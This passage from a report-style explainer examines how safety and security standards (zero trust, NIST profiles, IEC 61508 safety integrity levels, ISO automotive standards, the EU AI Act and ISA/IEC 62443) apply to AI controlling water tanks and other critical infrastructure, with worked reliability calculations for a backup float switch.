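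Zero trust verifies who sent a message but not whether the message is true. A level sensor stuck at 1.8 metres can pass this check, and so can an AI that opens the inlet because of the sensor's reading.

The guide contains recommendations, while the Department of War has set binding rules for its own OT. Nexus' *Pentagon Mandates Zero Trust Security Framework for Operational Technology Environments* (2026) reports that these rules comprise 105 activities, 84 of them mandatory. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the NSA added a guidance sheet on 8 October 2026, mainly for defence and national security networks, and that its announcement gave no deadline. This sheet does mention AI. ExecutiveGov reports the NSA's view that AI in OT creates new opportunities for disruption and that adversaries use AI to find targets and develop attacks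 faster.

### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI in any industry. In April 2026 it announced a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want the profile to cover predictable behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and to suit old equipment and scattered sites. One of their examples is an optimisation system that alerts its supervisors as it gracefully degrades, which would answer Bainbridge's worry about gradual failures that nobody notices.

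In the two-page note, NIST invites readers to send use cases and common questions and to point out gaps in existing guidance. The note contains no tests or thresholds, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile since, so a plant owner can't yet use the profile to choose or reject a product. NIST is also revising the first version of the underlying framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

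NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile is further along. The agency released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Because it addresses cybersecurity for organisations in general, it would help a water utility protect a model from tampering more than it would help the utility deal with a model that has drifted.

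### How safety standards assign reliability

Functional-safety standards are much older and more exact. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, engineers work out how reliable a protective function must be based on the harm it prevents.

Suppose the water tank's controller would cause an overflow once every ten years if nothing stopped it, and the utility will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The float switch may then fail in at most

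(1/5,000) / (1/10) = 0.002

of the cases where it is needed, or one in 500. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The middle column below applies to equipment that has to act once a year or less, and the right-hand column to equipment that acts more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
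| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The float switch needs SIL 2. For a simple device that fails at a steady rate λ and that staff test at intervals of T, the average chance of failure is about

λT / 2

If float switches of this type get stuck once in 100 years on average and staff test theirs once a year, the chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is too high. Testing every three months reduces the chance to 0.00125, which is low enough. This calculation covers only random hardware failures, so the engineer also has to show that the design itself is sound.

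Software doesn't wear out like a float switch, and a mistake in it can cause the same failure every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore relies on development methods for software instead of a failure rate. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and use stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

A neural network fits this process badly. In conventional software, an engineer can write the requirement "close the valve at 8.7 metres" and find the line of code that does it. For a network that detects overflowing tanks on camera, no one can fully describe what an overflow looks like, and no single weight corresponds to any one requirement. A test that runs every line of the program shows little, because the same few lines process every image. Retraining can change how the network responds to images that engineers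 have already tested, so each update invalidates part of the evidence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

Testing alone is a slow solution to this problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network fails in no more than one case in 500, engineers would need about 1,500 independent tests without a failure. Staged overflows could serve as these tests only if they resembled real ones in lighting, weather and everything else that affects the camera. For a system that works continuously at SIL 3, the equivalent is about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years on one machine.

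None of this forbids AI in the ordinary controls. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, already requires engineers to assume a rate of at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for ordinary controls not built to the safety standard, however good the product is. The safety case then depends on the float switch. Runtime assurance also relies on a separate safeguard, rather than the ordinary controls, for safety.

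### Standards written for learned components

Standards bodies have begun to address this gap. The technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) classifies AI by how it is used and how well existing safety methods apply to it. A camera that uses machine learning to replace the float switch would be part of the safety function and need the most evidence. An AI controller that only fills the tank is outside the safety function, but it can still affect safety by making the float switch act more often. A maintenance forecast on a separate network may have no effect on safety.

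The report then divides technology into three groups: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A small decision tree might fall into the first group, since an engineer can read all its branches. For the second group, the report discusses properties such as robustness and transparency, and architectures in which a conventional component supervises the AI. The report is informative only, so a product can't comply with or violate it. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

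Carmakers start from ISO 26262, which sets the required safety integrity by how severe a possible accident would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether people could avoid it. The last factor is hard to rate for automated cars. A rating that assumes the driver can usually intervene is only as reliable as the evidence that drivers can take over in time, and a driverless taxi has no driver to intervene.

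ISO 26262 deals with faults, but automated cars can also cause accidents because of weaknesses in their design, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function. Engineers who follow it search for conditions that trigger these hazards and reduce the number of hazardous situations they don't yet know about.

*Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) connects these two standards to machine learning. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from the behaviour required of the vehicle and specify the data they need. For example, a requirement to detect pedestrians at night would lead to a requirement for training and test images of people crossing unlit roads, including away from crosswalks, although somebody still has to think of that case. Engineers then use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable,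 and they keep monitoring after the car is on the road. The specification doesn't set a minimum accuracy for pedestrian detectors, so two companies could follow it and accept different error rates.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them. They draw on long engineering practice, but there has been little time to see how well the newer ones work, and comparing accident rates with and without them would take years.

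### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a law that puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The parts of a plant that this covers are not entirely clear. In the text adopted in 2024, the definition includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The passage excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

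A learned overflow alarm on the tank would clearly seem to qualify. The AI that opens and closes the inlet is a harder case, because the tank can't operate without it, but a bad command could flood a street. A demand forecast would probably not qualify, even though a bad one could leave a grid short of power. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task.

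Article 15 contains the requirements closest to resilience. High-risk systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must address the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. Where appropriate, high-risk systems must also have measures against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and similar attacks.

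Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or recovery time, and it permits backup plans without requiring them. It also applies to the AI system, whereas the town depends on the whole waterworks. A provider could document a very robust model and sell it to a utility that had removed its old controls. Other articles partly cover this gap. Article 14 requires a design that lets people override or stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people.

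For critical infrastructure, providers check compliance themselves, without an outside certifier. Fines for violations can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it to the authorities within two days of learning of it. These reports could provide accident records, which hardly exist for plant AI. However, a failure that operators corrected in an hour might not count as irreversible, and engineers could often learn the most from such failures.

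None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of products such as lifts. The dates moved partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to explain what phrases like "appropriate level" require in practice. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, so many plants could run exempt AI well into the 2040s.

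Most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to road vehicles. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle-approval rules.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI in American infrastructure has few guardrails. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The analogy supports keeping fallbacks such as manual valves, which cost far more to reinstall than to keep. But it doesn't show which of the available rules would have prevented the earlier problems.

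### Whether existing security standards are enough

Some industrial security specialists see little need for new rules. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), said in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards should have little risk from embedded AI. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, said in the same article that AI doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed.

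ISA/IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the permitted connections between zones). Reynolds argues that everything else is blocked by default. If a new PLC contains a model that tries to contact its manufacturer's server, the connection fails unless an engineer has allowed it. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that the ISA had already matched these standards to zero trust in August 2024.

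The article also cites an IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for it. The second figure covers only organisations that had breaches, so it can't show whether access controls prevent them. Organisations without breaches may lack the controls just as often. The breaches happened in business systems, not in plants.

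Reynolds is probably right about connections, but his argument doesn't cover a wrong command sent over a permitted connection. If engineers have allowed the AI to set the inlet valve, an order to open it at the wrong moment still comes from an approved machine over an approved connection.

| Problem | ISA/IEC 62443 | The nine agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI contacts an outside server | Blocks the connection unless engineers allow it | Have the supplier disclose such features and ask for a version that works on site |
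| An intruder takes over the AI's server | Limits which equipment the intruder can reach | Push data out, with no standing access inwards |
| The AI sends a permitted but wrong command | Can reject invalid values, but not plausible wrong ones | Safe operating limits, human intervention and a fallback |
| The model drifts | Outside its main purpose | Monitor performance and return to non-AI systems at a threshold |
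| Operators lose their manual skills | Outside its main purpose | Train them to work without the AI |

The agencies tell owners to fit AI into the security and safety processes they already have, and they don't reject the existing standards. Much of their advice on access, testing and backups would apply to any new software. Most of their disagreement with Reynolds arises because Reynolds is discussing security, while the agencies are also discussing failures that involve no attacker.

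Functional safety provides a better argument for existing practice. A good safety study already covers what happens if the inlet stays open for any reason, and the float switch works whether the cause is a neural network or a broken relay. In a plant with independent protection, many of the "new" failure states lead to physical events that its engineers have already considered.

The numbers in that study may change, however. The float switch's target of one failure in 500 was based on the controller needing to be stopped once every ten years. If the AI drifts and needs stopping once a year, an overflow would be expected once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000, even though the switch is as reliable as before. The utility could watch for this by recording every time the switch trips. At the assumed rate, two trips would occur by chance in only about one year in 200, so two in one year would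 be good reason to take the AI out of service and redo the calculation.
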